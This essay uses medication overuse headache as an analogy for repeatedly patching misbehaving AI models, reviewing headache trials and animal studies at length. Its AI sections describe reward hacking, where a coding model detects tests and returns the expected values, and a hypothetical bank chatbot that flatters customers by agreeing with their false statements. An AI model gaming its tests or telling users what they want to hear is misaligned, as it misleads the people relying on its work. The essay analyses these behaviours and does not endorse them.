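# Medication overuse headache as a precedent for repeatedly patching misbehaviour in deployed AI models

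## Background on medication overuse headache and AI patches

Medication overuse headache is a condition in which someone who already has a headache disorder, usually migraine, comes to have headaches on most days of the month while taking painkillers on many of them. In a typical case, a woman in her thirties might have migraine on about four days a month and treat each attack with a triptan, a class of drug made for migraine. The drug works, but the attacks then come a little more often, and she starts taking a tablet at the first hint of pain to avoid missing work. Two years later she has a headache on twenty days a month and takes a triptan on most of them. Each tablet still helps for a few hours, but her doctor suspects that the tablets are one reason she has so many headaches.

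The pace of this invented case is realistic. *Medication Overuse Headaches* (Diener and Silberstein, 2005) summarises a study of 96 patients in which daily headache developed after an average of 1.7 years of frequent triptan use, at about 18 doses a month. With simple painkillers, it took 4.8 years at 114 doses a month.

AI developers do something that looks similar. When a deployed model misbehaves, they patch that misbehaviour, and when another problem appears, they patch that too. If painkillers can worsen the headaches they relieve, repeated patches might also worsen a model's misbehaviour, and medication overuse headache would then be a useful precedent.

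### Diagnosis and prevalence

The current criteria for medication overuse headache come from the third edition of the International Classification of Headache Disorders (ICHD-3), published in final form in 2018. The patient must have a pre-existing headache disorder and have headache on 15 or more days a month. They must also have regularly overused one or more acute medications for more than three months, and no other headache diagnosis may fit better. Acute medications are drugs people take to stop a headache that has begun, whereas patients take preventive treatment regularly, whether or not they are in pain, to make attacks less frequent.

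The threshold for overuse depends on the drug. It is 10 days a month for triptans, opioids, ergotamine (an older migraine drug) and combination painkillers, which put several active ingredients in one tablet, and 15 days for simple analgesics such as paracetamol, aspirin or ibuprofen. For a patient who mixes classes without overusing any one of them, the threshold is 10 days in total. The thresholds are set in days rather than tablets, and Massey and Robertson (2021), in *Medication-overuse headache*, note that how often someone takes the drug seems to matter more than the total amount. The exact numbers are less reliable than they look because, according to ICHD-3, they are based on expert opinion rather than formal evidence.

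Most estimates put the condition at 1 to 2% of the population, or more than 60 million people, according to Melchior, Carlsen and Jensen (2026), in *Medication-overuse headache*. The true figure may be higher. Husøy, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The global prevalence of headache disorders of public-health importance*, pooled surveys of adults aged 18 to 65 from 17 countries and found a prevalence of 4.1%, with women affected more than twice as often as men. They call these cases "probable" because surveys can show that frequent headache and frequent drug use occur in the same person, but not which came first. The same surveys found that about as many people had headache on 15 or more days a month without overusing medication.

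Medication overuse headache is a large burden on those who have it. Husøy, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Global, regional, and national burden of headache disorders, 1990–2023*, attribute 20.8% of all headache-related disability to it.

### From ergotamine to the 2018 criteria

Physicians began to connect heavy ergotamine use with prolonged migraine in the 1930s (Vandenbussche, Laterza and colleagues, 2018, *Medication-overuse headache*). The first clear account came in 1951, when the American physicians Peters and Horton reported that patients with frequent headache who were overusing ergotamine improved once they stopped. In 1963 they described 52 such patients, all of whom had taken the drug daily, developed daily headache, and improved significantly after withdrawal (stopping or sharply limiting the overused drug).

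At first this seemed to happen only with ergotamine. But reports in the 1970s described it with mixed painkillers containing barbiturates or codeine, and in 1982 Mathew and colleagues argued that overuse of analgesics helped to turn occasional migraine into daily headache. The first edition of the international headache classification, in 1988, listed "drug-induced headache". Triptans went on sale in the early 1990s, and within about a year clinicians were seeing the same pattern with them. Many neurologists blame frequent treatment rather than any single compound, partly because the problem kept appearing with chemically different drugs.

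The second edition introduced the present name in 2004 and required that the headache resolve, or return to its earlier pattern, within two months of stopping the drug. This test was logical but awkward in practice, because a doctor could not confirm the diagnosis until after treatment. A 2006 revision dropped the requirement, and the 2018 criteria also leave it out. As Melchior and colleagues point out, the change lets doctors act earlier, but it also gives the same diagnosis to patients whether or not their headaches fade on withdrawal. A diagnosis today therefore records a pattern of headache and drug use without showing that the drug caused the headache in that patient.

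### How developers train, deploy and patch a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one word or part of a word at a time. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the process of setting these weights, and it usually happens in stages.

In pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next word in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the word that came next would have been slightly more likely. Repeating this over trillions of words gives the model a broad command of language and a great deal of knowledge, but does not make it a dependable assistant. Given a question, a pretrained model may answer it or may continue with five more questions, because some text consists of lists of questions.

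Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on example answers of the kind the developer wants, written by people or by another model. This training adjusts the model's weights to make such answers more likely.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers. The model attempts a task, a person, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For example, a coding model might earn a point whenever its program passes a set of tests. If the model can also earn the point by writing code that detects the tests and returns the expected values, training will reinforce that behaviour as readily as it reinforces solving the problem. Researchers use the term reward hacking for earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

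A developer deploys a model by making it available to users, for example in a chat application. The model's weights normally stay fixed after that, so conversations with users do not by themselves change the model. The developer can still change what users see by editing the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's message), adding a monitor (a separate model or detector that flags misbehaviour), or training the model further and replacing the old version.

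Any of these is a patch when the developer uses it to correct a misbehaviour they have noticed. The kinds of patch change different things inside the system, so they probably don't all carry the same risk.

A model's underlying tendency is how readily it misbehaves when the patch is absent or does not apply. Users of a patched model see only the misbehaviour that the patch doesn't prevent. Similarly, a migraine patient's diary of bad days shows the combined effect of the attacks and the tablets, not how many attacks there would have been without the tablets.

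### Three claims and their AI counterparts

The usual account of medication overuse headache bundles three claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the other two.

The theory of medication overuse headache is that frequent use of acute medication makes attacks more frequent. *Medication Overuse Headache* (Silberstein, 2025), a clinical manual entry, states with little hedging that frequent or daily use can turn episodic headache into chronic headache. Whether the drug is the cause remains in dispute, since people with more headaches also have more reason to take painkillers. The corresponding claim about AI is that repeated patching increases a model's underlying tendency to misbehave. If this is true of a model that has been patched five times, then without the patches it would misbehave more than it did before the first one. Evidence for the claim would have to show that the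 rate of misbehaviour had risen and that the patches had caused the rise, not just that the model still misbehaved.

One claim is that medication overuse headache occurs only in people who already have a headache disorder. This is partly true by definition, because the diagnostic criteria require such a disorder. The independent evidence comes from people who take painkillers for something else. Diener and Silberstein report that patients who regularly took fairly large amounts for arthritis did not have more headache than usual. *Medication-overuse headache* (Gosalia, Moreno-Ajona and Goadsby, 2024) describes a study of 110 rheumatology patients, of whom eight had chronic daily headache. In five of the eight, regular painkiller use had come first, and every patient with medication overuse headache had a history of migraine. These numbers are small, and a similar study at another rheumatology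 clinic fits the claim less well, because fewer than 2% of its patients who developed chronic daily headache had migraine. The claim is plausible, but there is little data to support it.

Its AI counterpart is that a patch does this kind of harm only in a model that already has the tendency the patch targets, and would not create that tendency in a model without it. Ordinary practice can hardly test this, because developers patch only models that have misbehaved. To test it, somebody would have to patch a well-behaved model on purpose.

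The remaining claim is that the worsening reverses on withdrawal. ICHD-3 states that the headache "usually, but not invariably" resolves once the overuse stops. Patients often get worse first, with withdrawal symptoms that generally last two to ten days. Vandenbussche and colleagues report that withdrawal has succeeded in around 50 to 70% of patients after a year. The accepted mark of a good response is a cut of at least half in headache frequency or in a related headache score. In studies that followed patients for up to six years, 40 to 50% relapsed. These are respectable results for a chronic pain condition, but withdrawal is far from a reliable cure.

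For an AI model, withdrawal means removing the patch and measuring again, and the analogous claim is that the underlying tendency then falls back to its earlier level. The analogy is loose here because a nervous system may recover over weeks once the drug is stopped, whereas fixed weights do not change on their own. If a patch altered the weights, someone has to undo the change by training the model further or restoring an earlier version.

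None of these headache researchers draws the comparison with AI, so the counterparts are hypotheses that need evidence of their own.

### Masking, rebound and recurrence

A patch can disappoint in several ways that look similar from outside, because in each case complaints stop for a while and then start again. A hypothetical bank chatbot helps distinguish them. In 20 of every 100 test conversations, it agrees with a customer's false statement. It learned to do this in reinforcement learning, where customjers' ratings were the reward and customers liked being agreed with.

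Suppose the bank adds a line to the system prompt telling the chatbot to correct false statements, and the rate of misbehaviour drops from 20 in 100 to 2 in 100. When a tester deletes the line, the rate returns to 20 in 100. The line masked the misbehaviour, meaning that it reduced the visible misbehaviour without changing the underlying tendency.

Suppose the developer instead fine-tunes the chatbot on several thousand corrected conversations about mortgages, the subject of most complaints. The rate falls to 2 on mortgages but rises from 20 to 35 on pensions, which none of the examples covered. The example answers corrected customers' mistakes about mortgage rules but warmly agreed with everything else they said, and the chatbot learned to do both. An unpatched copy still scores 20 on pensions, so the rise is a rebound, meaning that the patch itself strengthened the underlying tendency.

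In a third version of the story, the developer uses better examples, and the rate falls to 2 on every subject. Three months later, the chatbot goes through another round of reinforcement learning on the same customer ratings, and the rate returns to 20. A copy that never had the patch also has a rate of 20 after the same round. In this case, called recurrence, the misbehaviour came back because nobody had removed its cause, and the patch did not strengthen it.

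Masking, recurrence and rebound all have parallels in the clinic, but only rebound corresponds to medication overuse headache. A tablet that relieves today's attack but leaves the migraine as it was is masking. An attack that arrives next week because the patient still has migraine is recurrence. A neurologist would not diagnose medication overuse headache from either, because the diagnosis is meant for cases in which the drug has made the attacks more frequent. (An older name for the condition is "rebound headache", though doctors also use that phrase for the temporary flare when a patient stops the drug, which is not the sense meant here.) A developer who finds the bank's chatbot back at 20 has a problem to fix, but medication overuse headache gives no reason to think that the patch caused it. The comparison begins to apply if the chatbot is at 35 while an unpatched copy is still at 20.

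## How frequent painkiller use may make the brain more sensitive

To cause rebound, a painkiller must change something in the patient that persists after the tablet wears off. The leading candidate is sensitisation, a lasting change in the nervous system that lets weaker triggers cause pain.

The proposed sequence begins when someone with frequent migraine takes a triptan on many days of the month. Pain signals from the head travel along the trigeminal nerve, whose cell bodies sit in the trigeminal ganglion, near the base of the skull. With repeated exposure to the drug, these cells seem to make more of the substances that pass on pain. One is CGRP (calcitonin gene-related peptide), a small protein that nerve endings release during a migraine. Another is nitric oxide, a gas that can itself set off a migraine and that the cells make with the enzyme neuronal nitric oxide synthase. The cells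 then fire more readily, as do the brainstem cells that receive their signals, and the brain's pathways for damping down incoming pain weaken. A bad night's sleep that would not previously have caused an attack now does, and the patient takes more tablets, which makes further attacks more likely.

Chiarugi and Buonvicino (2025), in *Critical reflections on medication overuse headache in patients with migraine*, suggest that frequent painkiller use increases sensitivity to pain because cells overcompensate for the drugs' effects. Triptans and opioids act on receptors that lower cyclic AMP, a signalling molecule inside the cell. If the drug activates those receptors for weeks, they may stop responding, which leaves the cell with more cyclic AMP than before and switches on genes involved in pain. Anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen might have the same result through a different mechanism.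 They reduce the production of prostaglandins, which promote pain, and the cell may respond by becoming more sensitive to them. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why chemically unrelated drugs produce the same condition. It also fits an experiment by the same group, in which 30 days of either a triptan or an anti-inflammatory drug produced almost identical changes in gene activity in the trigeminal ganglia of rats.

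### Experiments in rats and mice

The best-known animal work, reviewed by Melchior and colleagues, is by De Felice and colleagues (2010). De Felice's group gave rats sumatriptan, the oldest triptan, for six days. The rats began to pull away from light touches to the face and paws, a sign of allodynia (pain from something that should not hurt). The allodynia faded after the drug stopped, and two weeks later the rats' responses to touch were back to normal. The researchers then gave them a chemical that releases nitric oxide. This brought back the allodynia, which was stronger than in rats that had never had sumatriptan, so the treated rats were still more sensitive even though they seemed to have recovered.

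The changes in the nerve cells also outlasted the allodynia, with more cells in the ganglion containing CGRP long after the drug had gone. Blocking CGRP removed the allodynia, but blocking substance P, another pain messenger that had increased, made no difference.

*Triptan-induced enhancement of neuronal nitric oxide synthase* (2010) tested the enzyme's role in a similar way. Rats given a selective blocker of the enzyme along with sumatriptan developed neither the allodynia nor the later oversensitivity to stress, even though their cells still made the extra enzyme. Preventing these effects by blocking the enzyme is better evidence of its role than a correlation would be. A mouse study, *Maladaptive activation of Nav1.9 channels by nitric oxide*, adds a possible next step, in which nitric oxide abnormally activates a sodium channel in the nerves around the brain after long triptan use.

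Green and colleagues (2014) tested whether sumatriptan lowers the brain's threshold for cortical spreading depression, a slow wave of intense activity followed by inactivity that crosses the brain's surface and probably underlies the visual disturbances some people have with migraine. Rats received either sumatriptan or salt water for six days. Two weeks after treatment ended, the researchers stimulated each rat's visual cortex with gradually stronger currents until a wave began. The rats given sumatriptan needed less current than the others, and the wave then activated more cells in the part of the brainstem that relays head pain. Topiramate, a preventive treatment for migraine, brought the threshold back to normal.

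Other painkillers have similar effects. In *Migraine susceptibility is modulated by food triggers and analgesic overuse*, four weeks of mefenamic acid, an anti-inflammatory drug, made animals more susceptible to these waves and more sensitive to touch and heat. In *Altered activity in the nucleus raphe magnus underlies cortical hyperexcitability*, long-term paracetamol increased the number of waves in rats. The nucleus raphe magnus is a brainstem region that helps to control incoming pain signals. When the researchers silenced it in rats that had not had paracetamol, they averaged 15.7 waves in 90 minutes, compared with 10.9 in rats whose nucleus was left active. A drug that weakened this region could therefore make the cortex more excitable, though there were only seven rats in each group.

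It is less clear how far these findings apply to patients. Chiarugi and Buonvicino point out that the rats became sensitised after six days and as few as three doses of sumatriptan, whereas patients usually take the drugs for months or years. The rats' paws also became sensitive, but patients typically report symptoms only in the head. In the group's own 30-day experiment, the forepaws became sensitive without matching gene changes in the nerve cells that serve them, which makes it less certain that the gene changes cause the sensitivity. More recent work with mice that lack CGRP also contradicts the idea that CGRP is essential. The role of nitric oxide synthase looks more certain than CGRP's, but the evidence for both comes from rodents.

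### Measurements in patients

Researchers can't easily examine a living patient's trigeminal ganglion, so human studies measure pain and brain activity instead. Munksgaard, Bendtsen and Jensen (2013), in *Modulation of central sensitisation by detoxification in MOH*, tested 35 patients before withdrawal and again two, six and twelve months later. At the start, they also compared the patients with 40 healthy people. Pressure on the head began to hurt at 137 kilopascals in the patients and 170 in the healthy group. Patients were also more sensitive elsewhere on the body, with a threshold of 213 kilopascals, compared with 274 in the healthy group. When the researchers pressed harder than the threshold, patients rated the pain in their heads at 61 on a 100-point scale, and healthy people rated theirs at 27.

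Those ratings improved after withdrawal. Of the 35 patients, 21 completed the study and remained free of medication overuse headache, and the average rating for head pain fell from 50 to 28 over the year. *Pain perception is altered in patients with medication-overuse headache* (2013), a conference summary of the same study, reports that the ratings were significantly lower by six months. It also reports that wind-up, the normal tendency for a repeated stimulus to hurt more each time, was missing before withdrawal and had returned by two months. The absence of wind-up is a little awkward for the theory, since one would expect a sensitised nervous system to show more of it than usual.

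The study is good evidence that these patients' pain systems were abnormal and that some of the abnormality was reversible. It is weaker evidence that the drugs were responsible, because it had no comparison group with equally frequent headaches and little drug use. Melchior and colleagues note that each migraine attack may itself lower the threshold for the next one. Munksgaard's group also reported an improvement in how much strong pressure hurt, but not in the pressure at which pain began. Neither measurement shows how weak a trigger can start a migraine, which is the threshold that matters most to the theory.

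In one brain-scan study, most of the affected regions recovered after patients stopped overusing painkillers, but one did not. In *Orbitofrontal cortex involvement in chronic analgesic-overuse headache evolving from episodic migraine*, Fumal, Laureys and colleagues (2006) used PET scans to measure how much glucose each brain region consumed, a rough indicator of its activity. They scanned 16 patients with chronic migraine who overused painkillers, before withdrawal and three weeks after it, and compared them with 68 controls. Before withdrawal, consumption was low in several regions that process pain, including the thalamus and the anterior cingulate, and high in part of the cerebellum. Three weeks after withdrawal, it was almost normal in all of these regions. In the orbitofrontal cortex, which is involved in decisions, reward and the control of pain, consumption was also low before withdrawal,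 and it fell further afterwards.

Fumal and colleagues suggest that this deficit, which also occurs in drug dependence, could make some patients likely to overuse painkillers again. The patients may equally have had it before they took their first triptan. Eight patients who overused combination painkillers or an ergotamine and caffeine preparation accounted for most of the deficit, so it may not be typical of the condition. The recovery elsewhere is also hard to interpret. The review *Imaging the brain and vascular reactions to headache treatments* notes that the study reported no limits on painkillers before the scan, so the first scan may have picked up the direct effect of a recent dose. *The cerebellum in migraine* points out that the study had no comparison group with occasional migraine, so the changes may reflect chronic pain in general.

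A later study fits the theory less well. In *Cortical and Subcortical Alterations in Medication Overuse Headache*, patients' brains responded more strongly to painful stimulation of the face after withdrawal than before it, while their pain ratings did not change significantly. Nine patients had a headache during the first scan and only two during the second, which may explain the difference.

Some human evidence suggests that the brain's own control of pain is weaker in people with medication overuse headache. Melchior and colleagues describe work by Cosentino and colleagues, who found abnormal offset analgesia in patients with chronic migraine and medication overuse headache. Offset analgesia is the sharp drop in pain that people normally feel when a painful stimulus eases slightly. This is again a difference between groups, so it does not show that the drugs caused the abnormality.

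The evidence for the sequence is uneven. Only animal experiments show that the drugs increase CGRP and nitric oxide synthase in trigeminal cells, and that earlier drug exposure lowers the threshold for spreading depression. There is evidence of heightened pain and altered pain control in patients, and some of this reverses after withdrawal. We don't need laboratory evidence to know that more attacks lead people to take more tablets. Withdrawal trials test whether stopping the tablets reduces the attacks.

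### Why an existing headache disorder seems necessary

People who take painkillers for arthritis or a bad back mostly don't develop chronic headache, at least if they have never had headaches, which suggests that painkillers don't sensitise everybody's pain pathways. Chiarugi and Buonvicino cite a group of rheumatology patients of whom 70% overused painkillers without reporting that their pain got worse. They add that a history of migraine is enough to put someone at risk, even if the painkillers are for something else. In *Analgesic Use*, Zwart and colleagues (2003) followed Norwegian adults for 11 years and found that painkiller use was linked much more strongly to chronic headache than to chronic neck or low-back pain. This could mean that painkillers do more harm in people with headaches, but Zwart and colleagues also infer that people with headaches are more prone to overuse.

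Cluster headache is a good test because its attacks, which are brief, one-sided and extremely painful, often respond to sumatriptan injections. Chiarugi and Buonvicino overstate the case when they say that daily injections do not produce medication overuse headache in these patients. *Medication-overuse headache in patients with cluster headache* (Paemeleire, Bahra and colleagues, 2006) described 17 patients who did develop it, 14 of whom had overused triptans. But most of the 17 had migraine or a family history of it, so the series may support the idea that a predisposition to migraine is the deciding factor.

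There are at least two possible explanations for this. The drugs may sensitise everyone to some extent, but only people prone to migraine have attacks that a weaker trigger can then set off. The effect of nitric oxide is somewhat similar, as substances that release it give most people an ordinary headache but give people with migraine a migraine. Alternatively, the drugs may sensitise only nervous systems already predisposed to headache. The rat experiments favour the first explanation, because healthy laboratory rats became sensitised despite having no known migraine. Chiarugi and Buonvicino speculate that humans may have lost this response during evolution and that it re-emerges in people with migraine. That would reconcile the second explanation with the rat results, but they offer the idea as a provocation. The biological basis of the predisposition is still unknown.

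### Why drug classes differ

Overuse tends to develop sooner with triptans and opioids than with other painkillers. *Medication overuse and drug addiction* (Takahashi, Ornello and colleagues, 2021) rates the risk as lowest for paracetamol and anti-inflammatory drugs. The higher risk with opioids has an obvious explanation, since they can increase sensitivity to pain even in people without headaches. The explanation for triptans is less clear. If a triptan and an anti-inflammatory drug produce nearly the same gene changes in rats, those changes can't explain why triptans cause problems sooner. Part of the difference may be due to the patients, since doctors prescribe triptans for migraine, while people take ibuprofen for all sorts of headache.

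Gepants seem to be the exception. These newer drugs stop an attack by blocking the receptor for CGRP, and Chiarugi and Buonvicino report that they do not cause medication overuse headache. Preventive antibodies against CGRP or its receptor even help people stop overusing other drugs, and up to 57 to 64% of patients did so in studies of ordinary practice. Gepants may be safer because they block one of the signals that sensitised cells produce in excess, but this can't fully explain the difference if mice without CGRP can still become sensitised. Gepants have also been in use for far less time than triptans, so a problem could still emerge.

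### What a true AI counterpart would look like

An AI counterpart of sensitisation would have to be a change inside the model, in practice a change to its weights. A line in the system prompt, like the bank's in the earlier example, doesn't change the weights, so its effect ends when someone deletes it. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do change them, so they could in principle have a lasting effect like sensitisation.

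The patch would also have to be the cause of the change. Green and colleagues could attribute the lower threshold to sumatriptan because they gave other rats salt water instead. The unpatched copy of the bank's chatbot allows the same kind of comparison, but Munksgaard and colleagues had no equivalent for their patients.

The change would then have to outlast the patch and make misbehaviour easier to trigger. Suppose the unpatched chatbot gives in when a customer repeats a false statement four times. The developer fine-tunes it to resist, then later trains it on other work until the correction wears off. If it then gives in after two repetitions while the unpatched copy still takes four, the patch has lowered the threshold. A test in which customers state their mistake only once could miss this, just as touch tests missed the sensitisation in De Felice's rats until the researchers added a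 trigger. Some fine-tuned models misbehave only in response to particular cues, but that alone would not show sensitisation, because the cue may have worked just as well before the patch.

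## How far trials show that the medicine causes the worsening

Painkillers could cause more headaches, for example through sensitisation. But a simpler explanation for why heavy users have so many is that migraine gets worse in some people for reasons unrelated to drugs, and people with more headaches take more painkillers. A diary showing that a woman went from four headache days and four triptans a month to twenty headache days and sixteen triptans would fit either explanation.

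### Why overuse and frequent headache would go together anyway

The simpler explanation is reverse causation, meaning that worsening headaches lead people to take more medicine. One-off surveys, like those behind the prevalence figures, can't rule this out.

Following people for several years helps because researchers can record drug use before the headaches get worse, but it does not remove confounding by indication, the bias that arises when the reason for taking a drug also affects the outcome. Suppose two men each have migraine on eight days a month. One finds his attacks increasingly hard to treat, so he takes tablets on all eight days and asks his doctor for something stronger. The other sleeps off half of his attacks instead of taking tablets. A year later the first man has headaches on eighteen days a month. His heavier drug use came first, but it may only have been an early sign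 that his migraine was getting worse. Researchers can adjust for how many headache days each man had at the start, but they can't easily measure whether his migraine was already getting worse.

Studies of treatment have a different problem, called regression to the mean. Headache frequency varies from month to month, and people tend to see a doctor after a bad spell. If a patient averages 15 headache days a month and seeks help after a month with 20, her next month will probably be closer to 15 whatever the doctor does. Researchers who stopped her tablets and compared the two months would attribute the drop to withdrawal. Melchior and colleagues add that natural fluctuation, placebo effects and preventive drugs started at the same time can all make withdrawal look more effective than it is.

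A randomised trial can deal with all of these problems if it compares patients who stop the drug with patients who don't. When chance decides who stops, the two groups should on average have equally severe migraine and equally bad recent months, so a later difference between them should come from how they were treated. Few trials have randomised patients this way, which is largely why the dispute has lasted so long.

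### The 2017 critique and the replies

Scher, Rizzoli and Loder (2017), in *Medication overuse headache*, argued that the evidence was too weak to support the causal claim. The observational studies were confounded by indication, and most withdrawal studies had no control group and often lost many patients. They judged that only a minority of overusers benefit from withdrawal, and only a minority of other patients from limits meant to prevent the condition. They thought doctors should regard frequent painkiller use as a sign of poorly controlled headaches, "and not invariably a cause", which leaves open the possibility that the drugs harm some patients.

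According to JournalFeed's *Is Analgesic Rebound Headache a Myth?*, a summary for doctors of the critique, withdrawal succeeded in fewer than a third of patients in five of the six studies that measured it. Scher and colleagues also pointed out that some anti-inflammatory painkillers are "probably effective" at preventing migraine. It is hard to see how regular use of a drug could both prevent migraine and make it more frequent, unless the effect depends on the patient or the dose.

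Vandenbussche and colleagues defended the diagnosis the following year. They argued that population studies and specialist centres had repeatedly found the same pattern, and that brain imaging had found changes specific to the condition. But they conceded that most withdrawal studies lacked control groups or randomisation, that the advice to stop the medicine rested on observational data and specialist consensus, and that no test could prove or rule out the condition in an individual patient. The repeated observations are also weaker evidence than they seem, because if sicker patients always take more tablets, every observational study will find the same association whether or not the tablets cause harm.

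Melchior and colleagues mention more useful evidence, which is that patients relapse when they resume overuse. If headaches become rarer when someone stops a drug and more frequent when they resume it, the drug looks responsible. But the order of events is uncertain here too, because people may start taking tablets again when their headaches return. They conclude that overuse can be both a consequence and a cause of frequent headaches.

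The answer may also depend on the drug. In a debate reported by MDedge, Rizzoli said that many of the concerns about overuse could be traced to opiates and drugs containing barbiturates, which are known to lead to headaches. He found other cases much less well defined. The disagreement is narrower than the critique's reputation suggests, because few specialists would defend daily opioids for migraine.

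### What cohort studies found

In *Acute migraine medications and evolution from episodic to chronic migraine*, Bigal and colleagues (2008) followed 8,219 Americans who had migraine but fewer than 15 headache days a month. A year later, 209 (2.5%) had developed chronic migraine. As Vandenbussche and colleagues report, people who took drugs containing barbiturates or opiates had about twice the risk of those who took simple painkillers or triptans. Anti-inflammatory drugs were associated with a lower risk of chronic headache in people with a low or moderate number of headache days, but with a higher risk in people who had more than ten a month.

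The result for opiates and barbiturates could mean that those drugs did harm, or that doctors prescribed them to patients whose migraine had not responded to anything else. The anti-inflammatory result could reflect a real threshold above which a helpful drug becomes harmful, or it could be that, among people with 10 to 14 headache days, those who took the most ibuprofen were already close to 15.

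The largest long-term study, *Risk factors for medication-overuse headache* (Hagen and colleagues, 2012), compared two surveys of the same Norwegian population taken 11 years apart. Of 25,596 people without chronic daily headache in the first survey, 201 (0.8%) had medication overuse headache in the second, or about 0.72 new cases per 1,000 people per year. The odds were about five times as high in people who regularly took tranquillisers at the time of the first survey. Having headaches on 7 to 14 days a month was also strongly associated with later medication overuse headache, and migraine raised the risk more than other headaches did.

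Hagen and colleagues found that smoking and physical inactivity predicted medication overuse headache but not chronic headache without overuse, which they took as a sign that the two conditions might be distinct. But the two groups differ by definition in how many painkillers people take, so anything that makes someone more inclined to take tablets will predict the first condition and not the second, even if the headaches have the same origin. The surveys were also 11 years apart, so they can't show whether a person's drug use or headaches increased first.

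Comparisons between patients who already have chronic headache are also hard to interpret. Massey and Robertson describe a study of 603 patients newly diagnosed with chronic migraine at a clinic in Taipei. The 320 who also had medication overuse headache did not have more headache days than the other 283. This does not show that the drugs are harmless, because the study included only people with headache on at least 15 days a month. If overuse had pushed some patients over that threshold, the comparison would not have revealed it.

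Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Three-month treatment outcome of medication-overuse headache according to classes of overused medications*, followed 309 Korean patients whose doctors had told them all to stop overusing medication. After three months, 143 had stopped, 133 had cut down and 33 had carried on. Comparing these groups can't reliably show whether stopping helps, because the patients were not randomly assigned to them. Those who cut down had started with a median of 24 headache days a month, compared with 30 in each of the other groups. Even the patients who carried on overusing became less disabled, and their average score on a standard questionnaire fell from 35 to 28. Some of that improvement may have come from preventive treatment, and some would probably have happened anyway.

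### Trials of stopping the drug

Patients in withdrawal trials usually improve a good deal. Pijpers, Kies and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioural intervention in medication overuse headache*, asked 179 patients in Leiden to stop all acute medication for 12 weeks, with no rescue tablets. Around nine in ten succeeded, which the trial defined as taking acute medication on no more than two days a month. Migraine days fell from about 15 a month to fewer than 9, and were still between 8 and 10 after 48 weeks.

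Preventive treatment is unlikely to explain the early improvement. The patients had to stop their preventive drugs at the start, and the half who received botulinum toxin did no better than those given a placebo. But every patient stopped the overused medicine, so the trial can't separate the effect of stopping from regression to the mean or the effects of having injections and regular contact with a clinic.

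The Leiden researchers randomised the amount of support patients got from a specialist nurse. At 24 weeks, patients with intensive support took acute medication on 5.3 days a month and the others on 7.5. The two groups had nearly the same number of migraine days, at 9.4 and 9.9. This is some evidence that small reductions in drug use don't affect headache much, at least once patients are below the thresholds for overuse.

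*Calcitonin gene-related peptide monoclonal antibodies and medication-overuse headache* (Rocha-Filho, 2025) describes a Danish trial in which Carlsen and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned patients either to stop painkillers completely for two months or to limit them to two days a week. Both groups, one of 35 patients and the other of 37, improved, but headache days fell significantly more in the group that stopped completely, and more of those patients returned to episodic migraine. Because the assignment was random, the trial supports the causal claim better than any of the cohort studies.

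This result doesn't fit the standard account perfectly, though. Two days a week is below every threshold for overuse, so both groups should have escaped the drugs' harmful effects, and they did recover from medication overuse headache at similar rates. The patients also knew which treatment they were getting, and those who gave up painkillers altogether may have expected, and reported, a greater improvement.

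#### Withdrawal compared with preventive treatment

Carlsen and colleagues later ran a trial that included patients who did not withdraw from painkillers. In *Comparison of 3 treatment strategies for medication overuse headache* (2020), they randomised 120 patients at a Danish specialist centre to three groups. One group stopped all painkillers for two months and was offered preventive treatment afterwards. Another stopped painkillers and started preventive treatment at the same time. The third started preventive treatment without withdrawing from painkillers. The patients began with a median of 27 headache days a month, and the researchers measured the change after six months.

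Massey and Robertson report that headache days fell by 8.5 with withdrawal alone, 12.3 with withdrawal and preventive treatment, and 9.9 with preventive treatment alone. The differences were not statistically significant. Comparing the last two groups estimates what withdrawal adds, because both took preventives from the start and only one stopped painkillers. Headache days fell by 2.4 more in the group that stopped. However, only 102 patients completed the trial, about a third of them in each group, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The trial also had no untreated group, so nobody knows how many of the 8.5 days would have disappeared without any treatment.

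Supporters of withdrawal often cite the trial's secondary results. Patients who withdrew and took preventives early were 80% more likely to return to episodic headache than patients who only withdrew (23 of 31, compared with 15 of 36). Both groups withdrew, so this comparison mainly tests the effect of adding preventive treatment early. Among patients who took preventives without withdrawing, 21 of 35 returned to episodic headache, not far below the proportion in the combined group.

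A larger American trial, the Medication Overuse Treatment Strategy (MOTS) trial, addressed the same question. Strauss described the plan in *Is Medication Overuse Headache Overdiagnosed and Treated Appropriately?* shortly after the 2017 critique, when many specialists hoped the trial would settle the matter. Schwedt and colleagues (2022) enrolled 720 patients with chronic migraine who were overusing acute medication, and gave all of them preventive treatment. Half also had to stop the overused drug, though they could take one from a different class on up to two days a week. The other half could keep taking the overused drug without limit.

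The main outcome, days with moderate or severe headache in weeks 9 to 12, was 9.3 in the group that stopped and 9.1 in the group that continued. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.0 days in favour of stopping to 1.3 days against it. As Rocha-Filho points out, patients told to stop did take less medication, so the null result can't be because everybody ignored the instructions. If the overused drugs were still causing many of these patients' bad headaches, cutting back on the drugs should have produced a visible difference.

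This result does not prove that the drugs are harmless. Twelve weeks may be too short. The patients who stopped could still take something else, and the earlier Danish trial suggests that partial restriction does less than stopping completely. The choice of outcome may matter most, because a headache that a triptan would have kept mild can become moderate if left untreated. Withdrawal could therefore reduce the number of attacks without reducing the number of days that patients rate as moderate or severe. Still, MOTS is several times larger than the Danish trials, and its result makes it unlikely that withdrawal adds a large benefit for patients who are already starting a preventive.

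#### Advice compared with usual care

The best evidence for the causal claim comes from a small trial in Norwegian general practice. In *Brief intervention for medication-overuse headache in primary care*, Kristoffersen, Straand and colleagues (2014) randomised 50 GPs to learn a short intervention or to treat patients as usual. The researchers then sent a screening questionnaire to 25,486 patients on the GPs' lists and recruited 60 with medication overuse headache. The trained GPs used a short questionnaire to assess how dependent each patient was on the medication, explained that overuse could be causing the headaches, and recommended taking less.

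After three months, the patients who got this advice had 7.3 fewer headache days a month than those who got usual care. Chronic headache had resolved in half of the advice group and 6% of the usual-care group. Vandenbussche and colleagues report that the benefit mostly lasted, with a reduction of 5.9 days at six months.

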